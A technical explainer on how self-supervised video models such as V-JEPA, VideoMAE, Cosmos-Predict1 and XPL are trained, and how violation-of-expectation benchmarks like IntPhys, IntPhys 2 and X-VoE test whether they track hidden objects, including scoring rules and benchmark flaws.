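L = (1/M) Σₖ ‖ ŝₖ − sₖ ‖₁

where M is the number of withheld tubelets, ŝₖ is the prediction for tubelet k, and sₖ is the second encoder's embedding of it. The bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two vectors' numbers.

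As with XPL, there is a risk of collapse, in which every tubelet gets the same embedding. XPL's frozen encoder largely prevents this, but V-JEPA's encoder has to keep learning. The second encoder is therefore a slowly averaged copy of the first. After each step, the program updates the copy's weights:

θ_copy ← α θ_copy + (1 − α) θ

where θ stands for the weights of the encoder in training. Bardes and colleagues start α at 0.998 and raise it towards 1. At 0.998, the copy moves 0.2% of the way towards the current encoder at each step, and after 500 steps its old weights still make up 37% of it. Training also treats the copy's output as fixed, the usual safeguard against collapse.

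Bardes and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why this works. When predicting a single number, the predictor minimizes the expected absolute error by outputting the median of the possible targets given the visible tokens. Once it does so, the encoder can reduce the loss further only by keeping more information about the visible tokens, which narrows the range of possible targets. The slow copy is meant to give the predictor time to stay close to the median. This explanation is a hypothesis and does not rule out collapse, because a constant embedding would still have a loss of zero. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) plan their training schedule for 112,500 steps but stop at 90,000, because the very small learning rates at the end would make the encoders partly collapse.

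### Three kinds of training mask

What the model practises depends on which tokens the program withholds. Xie and Alanwar distinguish tube masks, temporally-partial masks and causal masks. In the 4,096-token window, take a block of 8 by 8 patches and let the two masks that start partway through begin at the halfway point:

| Training mask | What it withholds | Tokens withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Tube | The block in all 16 pairs of frames | 1,024 |
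| Temporally-partial | The block in the last 8 pairs | 512 |
| Causal | Everything in the last 8 pairs | 2,048 |

V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 train with tube masks, which hide the same part of the frame throughout a clip. For each clip, Bardes and colleagues make one mask from eight overlapping blocks that each cover 15% of the frame, and another from two blocks that each cover 70%. Neighbouring frames look much alike, so if a block were hidden in only a few frames, the model could copy the missing content from the frames before or after. Tube masks prevent this, and they also gave the best results when Bardes and colleagues used the embeddings to classify actions and images.

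But tube masks don't train the model to remember an object that stays still. If a cup stays inside the masked block throughout the clip, the model never sees it and can only infer from the surroundings that a cup might be there. A temporally-partial mask hides the cup only after the model has seen it, so the model can predict correctly by repeating what was there.

If a ball rolls into the block instead, a tube mask may leave both its entry and its exit visible, and the model can interpolate between them. A causal mask also removes the exit, so the model has to extrapolate from the ball's earlier motion. It removes the rest of the scene at that time as well. The other two masks can leave patches visible right beside the block, and the model can then often fill in the block from its surroundings at the same moment, without using the past.

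### Why a withheld patch is not an occluded object

A training mask resembles an occluder because the model has to infer what either one hides. But the training target is always what the camera recorded, so when one object blocks another in the video, the target is the object in front.

Suppose a ball rolls across a table, passes behind a screen and comes out on the other side:

| Tubelet | What the camera recorded | What training compares with the prediction |
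|---|---|---|
| Withheld, ball on the open table | The ball | An embedding of the ball |
| Withheld, ball behind the screen | The screen | An embedding of the screen |
| Visible, ball behind the screen | The screen | Nothing |
| Withheld, ball just past the screen | The ball | An embedding of the ball |

In the second row, predicting the ball would give a higher loss than predicting the screen. A model can therefore become very good at predicting withheld patches without learning anything about what is behind a screen. A training mask also isn't part of the scene, so it can't contain an object or carry one away.

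Bardes and colleagues looked for signs of object permanence by training a separate network to turn V-JEPA's predictions into images. In some of the images, objects stayed consistent after a partial occlusion, and they describe this as an understanding of object permanence. The evidence is weak because part of each object was still in view and the images come from selected examples.

### What could reward memory for hidden objects

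Training most clearly rewards keeping track of the hidden ball when the ball reappears in a withheld tubelet, as in the last row of the table. Predicting the ball there requires information from before the occlusion, unless a visible tubelet shows the ball at a later moment. A visible tubelet often does, and V-JEPA's predictor can use it to infer the ball's earlier position because it uses the whole clip, including frames after the one it is predicting.

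Even when the earlier frames are the only evidence, the model doesn't have to represent the ball throughout the occlusion. A Transformer can use any visible token in the clip directly, so it can predict the ball's return from the tokens that showed the ball approaching the screen and the position of the withheld tubelet, skipping the frames in between. The model can therefore have a low loss on returning objects without representing them while they are hidden. RAM, by contrast, has to pass its probabilities through every frame in which the object is hidden.

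Predicting the ball's return correctly also reduces the training loss only slightly. If the ball covers four patches in the pair of frames where it returns, it accounts for about 0.1% of the 3,686 withheld tokens. Many clips contain no such event. A quarter of the samples that Assran and colleagues draw for V-JEPA 2 are still images repeated for 16 frames, in which nothing disappears. Only 5.6% of the samples come from Something-Something, a collection of short clips of people handling objects, with actions such as "Uncovering something".

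Clip length sets another limit. V-JEPA 2 trains on four-second clips for 240,000 steps and on 16-second clips for the last 12,000. If someone puts a toy in a drawer and takes it out a minute later, no training clip contains both events, and the model carries nothing over from one clip to the next.

The targets themselves could also reward the predictor for inferring hidden objects. The second encoder processes the complete clip before the program picks out the withheld tubelets, so its embedding of a screen can include information from other frames, such as the fact that a ball went behind it. If it does, the predictor has to infer the ball to match the embedding. But the content of these embeddings is learned, so the encoder could instead leave the ball out, and the predictor could then ignore the ball without increasing its error.

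Assran and colleagues see it as a strength that the model can leave details out, because it doesn't have to predict the position of every leaf on a tree. But a hidden object can be as hard to predict as a leaf. Garrido and colleagues suggest a related weakness, that V-JEPA may struggle to predict the return of a red ball if the ball appeared only at the start of the visible frames and was then hidden.

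### Predicting pixels or discrete tokens instead

VideoMAE, introduced in 2022, also masks tubes of patches, but it reconstructs their pixels. Because these targets come straight from the video, they can't collapse, and VideoMAE needs no second encoder. The pixels also can't contain any trace of a ball while it is hidden, so training rewards the model for remembering the ball only if it reappears.

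The program normalises each patch by subtracting its average value and dividing by its standard deviation, and the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the normalised patch. This removes the colour of any uniform patch, so a plain red patch and a plain grey one have the same target. The loss therefore can't distinguish the inside of a large red ball from a grey screen. Xie and Alanwar had to give their test ball a chequered texture because VideoMAE otherwise seemed to predict balls it had never been shown.

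Cosmos-Predict1, a family of models from the chip company NVIDIA, includes a version that predicts video much as a language model predicts text. A separate network, the tokenizer, first converts the video into discrete tokens from a vocabulary of 64,000. Each token covers 16 by 16 pixels and eight frames, so 33 frames of 256 by 256 pixels become five chunks of 256 tokens. A Transformer then predicts the tokens in order, and its loss is

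L = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is the i-th token. Guessing uniformly would cost 11.1 per token. Xie and Alanwar measured an average of 5.5 on natural video, about as much uncertainty as a choice among 245 equally likely tokens.

Cosmos never receives later frames, so it can't use an object's return to infer what was hidden. It has to predict the return from earlier frames, which makes memory more useful than it is for V-JEPA or VideoMAE. But memory mostly helps with the first few tokens that show the returning ball. Training always supplies the true earlier tokens, so once these include part of the ball, the model can predict the rest without remembering anything from before the occlusion. While the ball is hidden, the correct tokens are again those of the screen.

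### V-JEPA 2.1 and newer variants

The most recent Meta release in the family changes which tokens contribute to the loss. Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026), in *V-JEPA 2.1*, train on the visible tokens as well as the withheld ones. They also apply the loss at several layers inside the encoder and use separate tokenizers for images and video. *Human-JEPA* (2026), which adapts the method to videos of people, writes the loss in two parts:

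L = ‖ ẑ_withheld − s_withheld ‖₁ + λ ‖ ẑ_visible − s_visible ‖₁

Here ẑ is the predictor's output, s is the target embedding, and λ sets the weight of the visible tokens. The change is meant to make the embeddings record more precisely what is where. In the ball example, a visible patch of the screen now also has a target, which is the second encoder's embedding of that patch. Predicting this target rewards memory for the ball only if that embedding already includes information about the ball. Mur-Labadia and colleagues report better robot grasping and depth estimation, but neither tests memory for hidden objects. Xie and Alanwar did not test V-JEPA 2.1.

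Other variants change how the targets are produced. *Rethinking JEPA* replaces the slowly averaged copy with a frozen network already trained to reconstruct pixels. *LeVJEPA* (2026) is also designed to pretrain on video without the heuristics of earlier methods. According to *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026), most models of this type still regress embeddings and rely on an averaged copy, though some add loss terms to keep the embeddings varied, and others replace regression with classification or contrastive losses.

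*VJEPA* (2026), a separate model from V-JEPA despite the similar name, predicts a probability distribution over future embeddings instead of a single embedding. This change is more relevant to hidden objects because it would let the model represent a ball that may be in any of several places.

### What each objective predicts about memory

The losses treat such uncertainty very differently. Suppose a model has retained the information that a ball is somewhere in a withheld region, but the ball is equally likely to be in any of five patches. Every patch without the ball shows the same plain background.

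| Model | Best prediction for the five patches |
|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Background in all five |
| VideoMAE | One-fifth ball and four-fifths background in each |
| Cosmos-Predict1 | A 20% probability of the ball in the first patch, rising in later patches if the ball hasn't appeared |

V-JEPA 2 is trained with an absolute error, which is minimised by predicting the median of the possible targets. In each patch, four of the five possible targets are background, so the best prediction contains no ball, even though the ball is certainly present. A prediction without the ball therefore doesn't prove that the model no longer represents it, and a test has to allow for this.

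This makes moving objects harder for V-JEPA 2, because their positions become less certain the longer they stay hidden. But its tube masks provide training on moving objects and almost none on stationary ones. The objective alone doesn't determine which effect is stronger. If anything, VideoMAE should retain less information about hidden objects than V-JEPA 2, because its targets never include them.

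Of the three models, Cosmos is trained in the way that most strongly rewards retaining information about hidden objects. Its easiest case should be an object that stays still, since the model can repeat tokens from before the occlusion. An object carried inside a container should be difficult for all three models. Each would have to connect the object with a container that looks the same whether it is full or empty, and training would reward this only in clips where the container opens again.

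## Testing by surprise at impossible videos

V-JEPA's training rewards memory for hidden objects only indirectly, so researchers have to test whether the model develops it. Most use the violation-of-expectation test from infant research, measuring the model's prediction error instead of an infant's looking time. The test needs no labels for hidden positions, but it reduces each video to a single number, which many things besides a missing object can raise.

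### From prediction errors to a verdict

Garrido and colleagues cut each video into overlapping windows, usually of 16 frames. The model receives the first C frames of a window, called the context, and predicts the embeddings of the remaining M frames. The error for the window that starts at frame t is

S(t) = ‖ ŝ(t) − s(t) ‖₁

where ŝ(t) is the prediction and s(t) contains the second encoder's embeddings of the same M frames, computed from the whole window. A new window starts at every second frame, so a clip of 50 frames gives 18 windows.

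The program then turns the 18 errors into one surprise score by taking their average or maximum. Suppose an impossible event raises the error from 0.50 to 0.68 in two windows and leaves the other 16 unchanged. The average rises by only 0.02, while the maximum rises by 0.18.

Finally, the program compares videos. In a matched pair, the two videos show the same scene up to the impossible event, and the model is right if the impossible one has the higher score. A harder comparison mixes all the videos together and asks whether impossible ones generally score higher than possible ones. The two comparisons can disagree:

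| Scene | Possible video | Impossible video |
|---|---|---|
| One ball, plain background | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Three balls, plain background | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Three balls, patterned background | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The model gives the impossible video the higher score in all three matched pairs. Across all six videos, no threshold classifies more than four correctly, because the background and the number of balls affect the score far more than the impossible event does. Of the nine ways to pair an impossible video with a possible one, the impossible video scores higher in six, or 67%. A robot watching a single scene faces the harder task of judging it without a matched video for comparison.

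The IntPhys benchmark also has an official scoring rule that is easier than both. It puts videos in sets of four and compares the two impossible videos as a group with the two possible ones. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* reports that V-JEPA 2.1 scores 100% under this rule and 95.0% within pairs.

### V-JEPA on three benchmarks

Garrido and colleagues used three benchmarks. IntPhys uses simple simulated scenes to test object permanence, continuity (objects don't jump from place to place) and shape constancy. GRASP, also simulated, covers ten properties, including gravity, support and collisions. InfLevel uses real footage to test permanence, gravity and solidity (objects can't pass through each other).

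The table shows accuracy within pairs. The overall figures come from the largest V-JEPA. The permanence figures are averages over five smaller models trained on tutorial videos and 20 networks with random weights.

| Benchmark | Number of videos | Overall | Permanence, trained | Permanence, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | about 360 | 98% | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| GRASP | about 4,000 | 66% | 70.7% | 54.1% |
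| InfLevel | about 4,000 | 62% | 72.1% | 52.5% |

The untrained networks serve as a control. They have learned nothing about objects, so any accuracy above 50% must come from low-level differences between the videos. On GRASP's support test, these networks averaged 58.4%, which suggests that some pairs also differ in ways unrelated to physics.

The trained models beat the untrained networks on permanence in all three benchmarks, but not reliably on collisions, colour constancy or solidity. V-JEPA can't pass InfLevel's gravity and solidity tests because its windows are too short to include an earlier clip that shows whether a cup has a bottom. Its 62% averages those two tests with one that it can pass. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and the multimodal language models Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro did little better than the untrained networks.

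Garrido and colleagues retrained V-JEPA in several ways to find out what its IntPhys accuracy depends on. The training mask mattered less than expected. Hiding random patches instead of tubes lowered accuracy by about 5 points, compared with about 20 on ordinary video classification. Hiding the last quarter of each clip as well made the model slightly worse, although the surprise test requires predicting later frames from earlier ones.

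The source of the video had a larger effect. Models trained only on tutorial videos did best, and models trained only on Something-Something were close to chance, even though its clips show people covering and uncovering things. The amount of unique video made little difference. A model trained on the same 128 hours of tutorials, repeated to the equivalent of 30 years of video, still exceeded 70% on every property. A model with 115 million parameters exceeded 85% overall.

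### Events behind an occluder

IntPhys also has a private test set with 3,600 videos per property, which people recruited online had already rated. The table shows error rates for judging videos one at a time, where guessing would give 50%. V-JEPA is scored by its maximum surprise.

| Property | V-JEPA, in view | V-JEPA, occluded | People, in view | People, occluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 8.0% | 28.1% | 18.0% | 30.0% |
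| Shape constancy | 11.9% | 29.7% | 22.0% | 30.0% |
| Continuity | 7.8% | 43.9% | 28.0% | 47.0% |

Both V-JEPA and people do much worse when the impossible event happens behind an occluder, and both are close to guessing on continuity. A smaller V-JEPA made errors on 48% to 49% of the occluded videos for every property. Events in view reveal little about memory, so an overall score can overstate a model's grasp of hidden objects.

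The results are very different within pairs. Using average surprise, the large V-JEPA was wrong on at most 0.6% of occluded pairs, while people were wrong on 15% for permanence and 40% for continuity. The model may do so much better because it uses something that people can't see.

### The flaw in IntPhys

*Predicting Sight and Sound* identifies such a cue. IntPhys makes many of its impossible videos by joining the start of one rendered clip to the end of another so that, for example, one object becomes two behind a screen. The noise in the two renderings differs by one or two grey levels out of 255 and changes abruptly at the cut. In occluded clips, the cut comes seconds before the screen falls and reveals the impossible outcome.

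To test how much this cue reveals, the Meta researchers wrote a detector with no representation of objects or motion. It finds the first frame where the two videos differ and picks the one whose static background changes more at that point. It was right on 99.8% of 6,480 pairs. The researchers then removed the cue by copying pixels from the possible video wherever the two versions differed by no more than three grey levels. They call the corrected benchmark IntPhys v1.1.

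ViT-L, ViT-H and ViT-g in the table are encoder sizes, from smallest to largest. AVJ-WM is a world model by the same researchers.

| Model | Original IntPhys | Corrected | Corrected, permanence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, ViT-L | 70.3% | 58.4% | 59.5% |
| V-JEPA 2, ViT-H | 87.3% | 69.4% | 72.2% |
| V-JEPA 2, ViT-g | 64.3% | 64.7% | 67.3% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 92.4% | 64.6% | 58.4% |
| AVJ-WM | 99.4% | 70.8% | 66.4% |

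All five models remain above chance on permanence, where guessing would give between 47.9% and 52.1%, but none still has a near-perfect score. The original V-JEPA has no corrected score, so it is unclear how much of its 98% would remain. The comparison with untrained networks didn't reveal the problem because those networks evidently didn't detect the change in noise. The retraining experiments also used the original clips, so they may partly show which kinds of training make a model sensitive to the cut.

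InfLevel's real footage doesn't have this flaw, so its permanence result is better evidence than the 98%. V-JEPA 2.1 scored 80.6% on the same test, but V-JEPA 2 scored 63.4% with ViT-H and only 45.4% with the larger ViT-g, so bigger or newer models aren't reliably better.

### How the scoring rule changes the result

Context length affects both how much earlier video a model can use and how far ahead it has to predict. Garrido and colleagues tried contexts of 2 to 10 frames out of 16 and reported the score from the best length for each property, so their figures are best-case results. Using 2 frames for every property lowered V-JEPA's scores only slightly.

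Others have found the choice more important. *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports that the original V-JEPA averaged 50.7% over eight properties on GRASP with a fixed two-frame context, whereas Garrido and colleagues reported 66%. The encoder layer that supplies the embeddings also matters. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) found that V-JEPA 2 did better on IntPhys with embeddings from the middle of the encoder than from the end.

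On IntPhys, Garrido and colleagues instead computed the error for each starting frame with every context length and kept the smallest. This removes errors unrelated to physics, such as those that occur when an object enters the scene and the model can't predict its entry from a short context.

Xie and Alanwar compared this minimum rule with a fixed two-frame context on V-JEPA 2:

| V-JEPA 2 encoder | Two context frames | Minimum rule |
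|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 61.4% | 45.0% |
| ViT-H | 84.2% | 70.0% |
| ViT-g | 54.2% | 48.9% |

Their version of the minimum rule does not reproduce the published figures for V-JEPA models, which range from 87% to 98%. They varied only the context length, while Garrido and colleagues also varied the window length and frame rate, and the 98% came from an older model. The 70.0% is therefore not a failed replication of the 98%. But changing only the rule for combining a model's errors can change its score by 14 points. The rule also changes how retrained models rank, and some of them score higher without getting better at keeping track of hidden objects.

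One reason for the drop may be that taking the minimum can remove the surprise that the test is meant to detect. Suppose an object vanishes in the middle of a clip. The vanishing falls among the predicted frames in seven windows with a two-frame context, but in only three with a ten-frame context. In the other four, the longer context already includes the vanishing, so the model has less left to mispredict. Taking the minimum can then select that low error.

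The scoring rule also limits how much memory the test can measure, because a 16-frame window lasts only 2.1 seconds at 7.5 frames per second. With a two-frame context, the model can use its memory of an object only if the object is visible in those two frames and its absence becomes apparent within the next 1.9 seconds. If a screen hides an object for longer than the whole window, no context length gives the model evidence that the object was there, so a correct answer can't come from memory of it.

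### IntPhys 2

A newer benchmark tests occlusion more directly. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, present 1,416 realistic simulated videos of about ten seconds each, in which objects go out of view behind something or because the camera turns away. The videos test four principles:

- **Permanence:** objects don't appear or vanish without a cause.
- **Immutability:** objects keep their shape and structure.
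- **Spatio-temporal continuity:** objects move along unbroken paths.
- **Solidity:** objects don't pass through one another.

The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path with or without a brick in the way. The ball can roll straight on only if there is no brick, and it can change direction only if there is one. A model that is always worse at predicting one of these movements will therefore identify the impossible video in only one of the two cases.

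| | Main videos | Held-out videos |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96.4% | 92.4% |
| V-JEPA 2, ViT-H | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| V-JEPA | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| Cosmos-Predict1 | 49.4% | 48.8% |

The human figures are majority votes of three people who rated each video separately. Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and chose the best for the main videos, so even the few points above 50% may overstate what the models can do.

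They suggest that longer occlusions are one reason for the low scores. However, Xie and Alanwar gave V-JEPA 2 windows of 48 frames, or eight seconds, and it scored only 52.8% to 54.0% across six context lengths. Evidently, including earlier frames in the window doesn't ensure that the model uses them.

In results from 2026, models that answer in words scored much higher than models that predict video. *Predicting Sight and Sound* reports scores between 47.2% and 53.8% for V-JEPA 2 and 2.1, all within the range expected from guessing. The paper also reports 77.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 74.6% for Google's Gemini-4 Argon, which judged each video without a matched partner. These two scores are far above those of 2025's language models but still well below people's. A language model's answer isn't a prediction error, so its score doesn't show whether surprise scoring works or whether the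 model followed the object while it was hidden.

Some researchers have trained classifiers to detect impossible events from a frozen model's embeddings. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), these classifiers judged roughly 55% to 68% of individual videos correctly. Results depend heavily on the type of classifier. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), V-JEPA 2 scored 41.2 with a simple linear classifier and 78.4 with one that could combine information across time, and VideoMAE rose from 35.3 to 76.5. The embeddings may therefore contain information that the surprise score doesn't capture, but a powerful classifier can also learn the physics from its own training examples.

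*GEOPHYS* (2026) instead measures the geometry of the embeddings. With V-JEPA 2's embeddings, it reached 59.5% within pairs, two points more than the surprise score. An ensemble of several models reached 93.3%, but *GEOPHYS* built the ensemble by repeatedly adding whichever model helped most, which can favour combinations that score well by chance.

### Training on what children see

If infants learn these principles from a few months of experience, V-JEPA may need a different kind of video more than a larger amount. In the opinion paper *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training a V-JEPA on SAYCam, 472 hours of footage from head cameras worn by three children between the ages of 6 and 32 months.

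| Model | Training video | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | SAYCam, 472 hours | 50% |
| VideoMAE | SAYCam | 53% |
| V-JEPA | Tutorials, 128 hours | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Over 1.7 million hours | 52% |

Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of video may not be enough. They suggest adding records of the child's movements and actions, since children may learn physics partly by relating what they do to what they see.

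The experiment gives only weak support for this conclusion. All four models are so close to chance that the benchmark can't show which training video is better. SAYCam also includes only about two hours of each child's week.

The SAYCam model may simply have trained too little. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) reports that the model's released file records training on 467,232 clips, or about 260 hours of video. This is less than one pass through the data, whereas V-JEPA 2 processed almost 900 times as many clips. Xu and Cai trained their own V-JEPA on 868 hours of similar footage, with about 1,500 hours of video in total. It scored near 50% on Physical Concepts, the test videos made for PLATO, and in the mid-50s on IntPhys. That is still very little training by V-JEPA's standards. Neither group trained a version with information about the child's movements.

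### What else can raise the score

A prediction error measures how hard something was to predict, and impossible events aren't always harder to predict than possible ones. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) shows this with a simulated sphere that falls towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each case, the sphere either stops at the height of the platform or keeps falling.

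| Scene | Sphere stops | Sphere keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error |
| Opening | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error |

Across 256 versions of the scene, V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the sphere stopped, whether or not anything was there to stop it. If a benchmark contained only the scene with the opening, the model would seem to understand support. Testing both scenes prevents this mistake, because higher error for stopping is correct in one and incorrect in the other. The sets of four videos in IntPhys 2 provide the same protection, which may be part of the reason V-JEPA 2 scores near chance there.

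Hristov and colleagues also chose a threshold on separate scenes and used it to judge videos one at a time. The threshold was 53.9% accurate and wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible videos as impossible, including every one in which the sphere came to rest on the platform.

Appearance affects the error too. When Hristov and colleagues replaced real clips with a single repeated frame, V-JEPA 2's average error rose, even though nothing happened in the altered clips. Shifting the colours throughout a clip lowered the error. In these experiments, the encoder processed the whole window before the context was selected, so the prediction could use some information from the frames it was supposed to predict. The results may not hold when the encoder sees only the context frames.

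Xie and Alanwar tested V-JEPA 2 on filmed magic tricks in which people had marked the surprising moments. The model's prediction error aligned with those moments no better than the amount of motion in the video did.

One way to exclude some of these influences is to measure the error only where and when the impossible event becomes visible. Xu and Cai did this by marking the patches in which the possible and impossible videos differ. They then compared the local verdict with the usual one, based on all the patches, for an early version of their model:

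| Verdict on 150 pairs | Local verdict right | Local verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Usual verdict right | 47 | 19 |
| Usual verdict wrong | 24 | 60 |

In 19 of the 66 pairs that the usual score got right, the error was not higher at the place where the impossible event appeared, so the correct result came from other parts of the frame. In 24 other pairs, the error was higher at that place, but errors elsewhere cancelled this out and the usual score was wrong. The model was slightly below chance by both measures, so some of the disagreement is probably noise.

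Accuracy can change considerably in better models too. When Xu and Cai counted only the error in the marked patches, the SAYCam model's accuracy on continuity fell from about 80% to 54%, while that of the large original V-JEPA rose from about 68% to 73%. But for a hidden object, even this local error can be measured only once the outcome is in view. A model could score well by working out at that moment what should appear, without having represented the object while it was hidden.

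## Testing whether a model can explain what happened behind a screen

If a ball rolls behind a wall and comes back out on the same side, a viewer who assumes there is nothing behind the wall should be surprised, but a viewer who supposes that the ball hit something has no reason to be. Dai and colleagues designed X-VoE (short for "explanatory violation of expectation"), the set of test videos released with XPL, to tell these two viewers apart. The idea comes from infant research, where, according to Peking University's *The Science Behind Physical "Magic"* (2023), people were surprised only by events they could not explain.

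### One scene in three settings

X-VoE shows the same kind of event in up to three settings, which differ in when the wall rises. In the blocking scene, a ball rolls behind the wall, where a fixed cube may be in its path.

| Setting | When the wall rises | Ball comes back | Ball comes out on the far side | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | At the start and end, showing a cube | Possible | Impossible | 100% |
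| Hypothetical | Never | Possible | Possible | 50% |
| Explicative | Only at the end, showing a cube | Possible | Impossible | 100% |

The score is the share of matched pairs in which the model's surprise is higher for the impossible video. In the hypothetical setting, both videos are possible, so one of them has to be labeled impossible. An ideal model's surprise should be about the same for both, so small random differences determine which is higher in each pair, and the score is near 50%.

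The explicative setting is the hardest because the evidence arrives late. When the ball comes out on the far side of the wall, nothing looks wrong. The wall then rises and reveals a cube that the ball must have gone straight through.

### Three imaginary agents

Suppose one agent looks for a hidden cause, while a second predicts only from what it has seen. The second agent expects the ball to keep rolling unless it saw a cube earlier. Each agent gets one point of surprise for every event it can't explain.

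| Setting | What the ball does | Surprise of the agent that explains | Surprise of the agent that only predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Comes back | 0 | 0 |
| Predictive | Comes out on the far side | 1 | 1 |
| Hypothetical | Comes back | 0 | 1 |
| Hypothetical | Comes out on the far side | 0 | 0 |
| Explicative | Comes back | 0 | 2 |
| Explicative | Comes out on the far side | 1 | 1 |

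In the explicative setting, the predicting agent gets one point whenever the wall rises to show a cube it had not predicted, and another if the ball has come back. The explaining agent has already inferred a cube from the rebound, so the cube is unexpected only if the ball seemed to roll through without being blocked.

A third agent guesses, giving each video a random score. If chance settles ties and the far-side video always carries the "impossible" label, the three agents score as follows:

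| Agent | Predictive | Hypothetical | Explicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Only predicts | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The predictive setting can't separate explaining from predicting, and the hypothetical setting can't separate explaining from guessing. The explicative setting separates all three here, but only the hypothetical setting would expose a model whose error is always higher when the ball comes out on the far side, perhaps because the ball then crosses more of the picture. Such a model would score 100% in all three settings without understanding the scene.

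*Back to the Features* (2025) reports that DINO-world, a world model built on DINO image features, scored 0.0% on the collision test in GRASP, one of the benchmarks used for V-JEPA. Guessing would score about 50%, so a score of zero means that DINO-world's error was consistently higher for the possible video than for the impossible one.

### Collisions, falling cubes and a window

The collision scene replaces the cube with a second ball of a different colour. If a red ball hits a hidden blue one, only the blue one should roll out. In the impossible version, the red ball passes through the blue one and rolls out. When the wall never rises, a ball of either colour may roll out, because there may have been no blue ball.

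In the permanence scene, cubes fall behind a wall. In the predictive setting, the video first shows that the floor is empty. Three cubes then fall, and the wall rises to reveal three cubes or, in the impossible version, fewer. In the hypothetical setting, the wall hides the floor from the start, and either two or three cubes fall. The wall then rises to show three cubes in both cases, which is possible even when only two fell because one could have been there all along. This scene has no explicative setting because the end of the video offers no further evidence.

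In the continuity scene, a ball rolls behind a wall with a window in its lower half and comes out on the other side. It may or may not appear in the window on the way. A single ball could not cross without appearing there. If the wall never rises, though, two identical balls could explain the absence, one that stopped before the window and another that started beyond it. Dai and colleagues cite infant research by Andréa Aguiar and Renée Baillargeon as a precedent for this two-object explanation. In the explicative setting, the wall rises at the end and shows that there is no second ball.

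Three scenes have three settings each and a fourth has two, which makes 11 groups. Each group has 1,000 pairs of videos, for a total of 22,000 videos. Colours, wall sizes and most of the objects' positions vary at random, but the balls and cubes are always the same size.

### How XPL turns an explanation into a score

XPL first fills in the hidden objects and then checks the completed scene in two ways:

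s = s_img + s_dyn

s_img = Σₜ MSE( Iₜ , D(z̃ₜ) )

s_dyn = Σₜ MSE( D(z̃ₜ) , D(f_dyn(z̃ up to frame t−1)) )

Here Iₜ is the real frame, z̃ₜ is the completed set of object embeddings, D is the decoder that turns embeddings into a picture, and MSE is the average squared difference between two pictures. The first term measures how closely the scene XPL infers matches the real frame, and the second measures how closely it follows the motion the dynamics model has learned.

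In the explicative video where the ball comes out on the far side, the cube is visible at the end, so XPL can also fill it in for the earlier frames. The completed scene then shows the ball rolling through the cube, which the dynamics model should not predict, so s_dyn rises. If the ball comes back and the wall stays down, the cube that XPL infers accounts for the rebound, and s_dyn should stay low.

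When Dai and colleagues scored the videos with each term separately, s_dyn worked better for collisions and blocking, and s_img worked better for permanence and continuity. This makes sense because a ball passing through a cube breaks a rule of motion, whereas a missing cube or an empty window doesn't match the picture.

### XPL against PLATO and PhyDNet

Dai and colleagues compared XPL with PLATO, which predicts object by object but doesn't fill in hidden objects, and with PhyDNet, which predicts whole video frames. All three did well in the predictive setting. In the explicative setting, only XPL consistently scored above 50%.

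PhyDNet scored close to the ideal 50% in the hypothetical setting, but evidently not by considering what might be behind the wall, since it was also at chance in the explicative setting. It predicted well when the contents were shown and was close to guessing otherwise, which doesn't exactly match any of the three imaginary agents.

The best evidence that XPL can explain hidden events is the change in its score between the hypothetical test and the explicative test, in which the wall rises at the end. Dai and colleagues report this gap for blocking and collision, and present it as a measure of explanatory ability. For collision, it is close to 90%. However, an ideal model would score 50% on the hypothetical test and 100% on the explicative test, a gap of only 50 points. If XPL's gap is also in percentage points, its hypothetical score for collision can't be much above 10%, because its explicative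 score can't exceed 100%. That would mean XPL strongly favoured one of two videos that were both possible.

The likely reason is that XPL's reconstruction doesn't show the first ball stopping when the wall stays down. The inferred collision then breaks the learned rules of motion, so a possible event gets a high surprise score.

The residual connection in XPL's dynamics model improved the explicative scores for collisions and blocking, but not the hypothetical ones. Dai and colleagues suggest that it links neighbouring frames more closely, which helps XPL infer earlier states from later ones. This can only work if a later frame shows the hidden object.

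A second measure, the holistic metric, compares every impossible video with every possible one from the same scene, across all settings. XPL and PLATO both did better on it than PhyDNet, but were far from perfect. XPL clearly beat PLATO on collision, blocking and permanence, but Peking University reports that it "falls behind in continuity".

A model can earn partial credit on the holistic metric through prediction alone. With the surprise points in the example above, the agent that explains would score 100%, the one that only predicts would score 62.5%, and the one that guesses would score 50%. A score somewhat above chance therefore doesn't show that a model can explain what happened behind the screen.

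### Why continuity defeats XPL

XPL's second Transformer can add an unseen object to the scene, but XPL can't infer that what looks like one ball is actually two identical balls, because its input fixes each object's identity.

XPL therefore infers a single ball passing the window in every setting, and an empty window always raises s_img. This is correct when the video shows that there is only one ball, but it is a mistake in the hypothetical setting, where two balls would explain everything the video shows.

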